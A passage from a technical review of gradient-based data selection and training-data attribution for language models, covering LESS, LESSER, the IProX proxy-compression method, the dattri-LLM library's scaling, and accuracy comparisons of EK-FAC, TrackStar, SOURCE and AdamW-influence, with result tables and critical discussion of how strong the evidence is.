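| Hidden-state similarity, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Everything | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

On this model, and on Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, LESS beat random selection on every task by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the full dataset in five of the nine combinations of model and task.

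Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them took only 17.7 GB. The short initial fine-tuning run was necessary. Gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2 over the three tasks, about the same as random selection (46.0) and below LESS (49.3). Projections to between 1,024 and 8,192 dimensions all beat random selection, and higher dimensions gave better results.

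An improvement in the fine-tuned model is good evidence that the roughly 13,500 selected examples are useful as a group. It is much weaker evidence that individual scores are accurate, because random errors largely average out over so many examples. It also doesn't show that the scores explain one particular model. Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B worked about as well for Mistral-7B as those chosen with Mistral-7B's own gradients, and Xia and colleagues found that even a model with 14 million parameters could be used to choose useful data for much larger ones.

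### How well gradient-based selection replicates

Later results are mixed. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared popular strategies for selecting instruction data across several datasets, selection sizes and benchmarks. The strategies often failed to beat random selection consistently, and selecting the data could cost more than fine-tuning on all of it. These findings are not specific to projected gradients, but they are a good reason to distrust a gain shown with one dataset and a few benchmarks.

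*LESSER* (2026) kept LESS's selection procedure but used only the gradients of the output layer. The resulting models were competitive with those from LESS. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, examples with higher *LESSER* similarity scores generally led to a lower loss on the task after fine-tuning, though this relationship was somewhat weaker than for LESS. A newer version of hidden-state similarity, which uses no gradients, was also competitive on several benchmarks.

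Restricting TRAK to the last layer cut its LDS by roughly two thirds. If a similar restriction barely changes the outcome of data selection, benchmark scores after fine-tuning are probably too insensitive to detect large differences in attribution accuracy.

Liu and colleagues reproduced a positive result with gradient dot products computed during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions and, at every step, dropped the half of the batch that was least aligned with an example of dialogue summarisation. Perplexity on held-out summaries ended at 5.11 when they selected examples separately for each layer, compared with 6.31 when they trained on every example. They did not compare this with dropping a random half, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from training less on unrelated data.

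### Compressing the model instead of the gradients

LESS still has to run the full model on every candidate. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compress the model itself and compute the scores from the smaller copy. Their method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix W with Ŵ, the product of two thin matrices.

The standard way to do this, singular value decomposition, keeps Ŵ close to W without accounting for which errors affect the loss. For a layer with input activations a and output gradient δ, replacing W with Ŵ changes the loss by about δᵀ(Ŵ − W)a. IProX chooses Ŵ to keep the average square of this quantity small. Under K-FAC's independence assumption, this amounts to weighting the error by K-FAC's two matrices, A and S. A short training stage then brings the copy's gradients and outputs closer to the original's.

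For Llama3.2-3B, they selected 5% of an instruction dataset with each proxy and averaged the fine-tuned model's scores on the same three benchmarks that LESS used:

| Model used for selection | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B itself | 3 billion | 49.05 |
| IProX | 2.5 billion | 48.97 |
| IProX | 1.8 billion | 47.94 |
| IProX | 1.3 billion | 47.54 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 1 billion | 47.35 |

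With ordinary singular value decomposition, the three compressed models scored between 44.94 and 46.63, worse than using Llama3.2-1B, so the weighting matters. But the smallest IProX model scored only 0.19 points higher than Llama3.2-1B. For comparison, LESS's scores on single benchmarks in Xia and colleagues' experiments had standard deviations of 0.3 to 2.4 points over three seeds.

Computing the scores took about 90 minutes with the full model and 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including the time to build the proxy. Chen, Qi and colleagues tried up to twelve combinations of settings for the training stage. Each combination took three to five minutes, so a full search would use up most or all of the time saved unless the same settings work for other models.

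On Gemma3-4B, data selected with each of the three IProX proxies led to higher average benchmark scores (45.65 to 47.06) than data selected with the original model (45.16). A proxy that reproduced the original's influence scores perfectly would select the same examples and get the same result, so the improvement must come from noise or from differences that happen to help, such as a more varied selection. Benchmark scores therefore cannot measure how faithfully a proxy preserves influence.

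IProX does not use random projection, which Chen, Qi and colleagues describe as the most time-consuming step in LESS when all the weights are trained. In principle, one could use the smaller model to compute gradients faster and random projection to compress them for storage.

### Speed at 110 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, shows how large a model current software can handle. They used it to run gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs. Averaged over their comparisons, dattri-LLM had 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. It was the only library to run K-FAC and EK-FAC on models larger than 32 billion parameters, although another library, Bergson, also ran dot products at 110 billion.

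Part of the speedup arises because the libraries ran different computations. dattri-LLM projected each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 entries, while some competitors did not support this projection or still built curvature matrices at full size. In a separate test on a 410-million-parameter model with equal batch sizes, dattri-LLM was 1.6 to 2.5 times faster than LogIX, the library for LoGra, at projected K-FAC and EK-FAC. For projected dot products, it was no faster than Bergson.

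The test at 110 billion parameters also used a small workload of 512 sequences and four queries. dattri-LLM processed 5.6 sequences per second with EK-FAC. At that rate, scoring as many sequences as C4 has passages would take about two years on the same four GPUs. The benchmark shows that the computation fits in memory and is fast enough to be useful for fine-tuning datasets, but it did not measure accuracy at this size.

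### Accuracy at 7 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. To make retraining feasible, they studied only a short period of additional training, in which each model trained for 16 steps on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. They then repeated those steps 50 times from the same starting point, leaving out one sequence each time, and recorded the change in loss on 64 queries. Fidelity in their plots is the rank correlation between the attribution scores and these changes, so it measures accuracy against retraining rather than agreement with uncompressed scores.

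Each cell gives the correlation and the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 GPU. A dash means the method exceeded the memory or disk space limits.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, ten random masks | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
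| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, 64 × 64 projection | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

AdamW-influence is another form of unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of each example through the remaining steps of the AdamW optimiser. The masked version averages scores over ten masks, each of which keeps 8,192 random gradient entries per layer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this version was much more accurate than EK-FAC with full gradients and about twenty times faster. In this test, using information about the training steps evidently helped accuracy more than using complete gradients at the final checkpoint.

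Projection did not clearly harm EK-FAC on the two smaller models. On OLMo-3-7B, it lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303 but made the calculation 27 times faster. A projection of fixed size may therefore lose more accuracy on larger models, which would agree with Chang and colleagues' results for the projection dimension. But the evidence is one training run per model with 50 removed sequences, so the trend is uncertain.

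TrackStar did relatively poorly, perhaps because this test measures something different from a search through C4. All the sequences had the same length, so normalisation had no very long passages to suppress. Rescaling every gradient to unit length also discards its size, even though examples with large gradients often affect the model more. SOURCE, the most accurate single-model method in the FashionMNIST test, fell from 0.773 on GPT-2 to 0.275 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a ranking of methods on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

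These correlations also weaken the case for using agreement with EK-FAC as a substitute for retraining, since EK-FAC reached only 0.402 at 7 billion parameters. That figure comes from 16 steps of extra training on about 65,000 tokens. It covers none of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining text, which is presumably the source of most of the model's knowledge.
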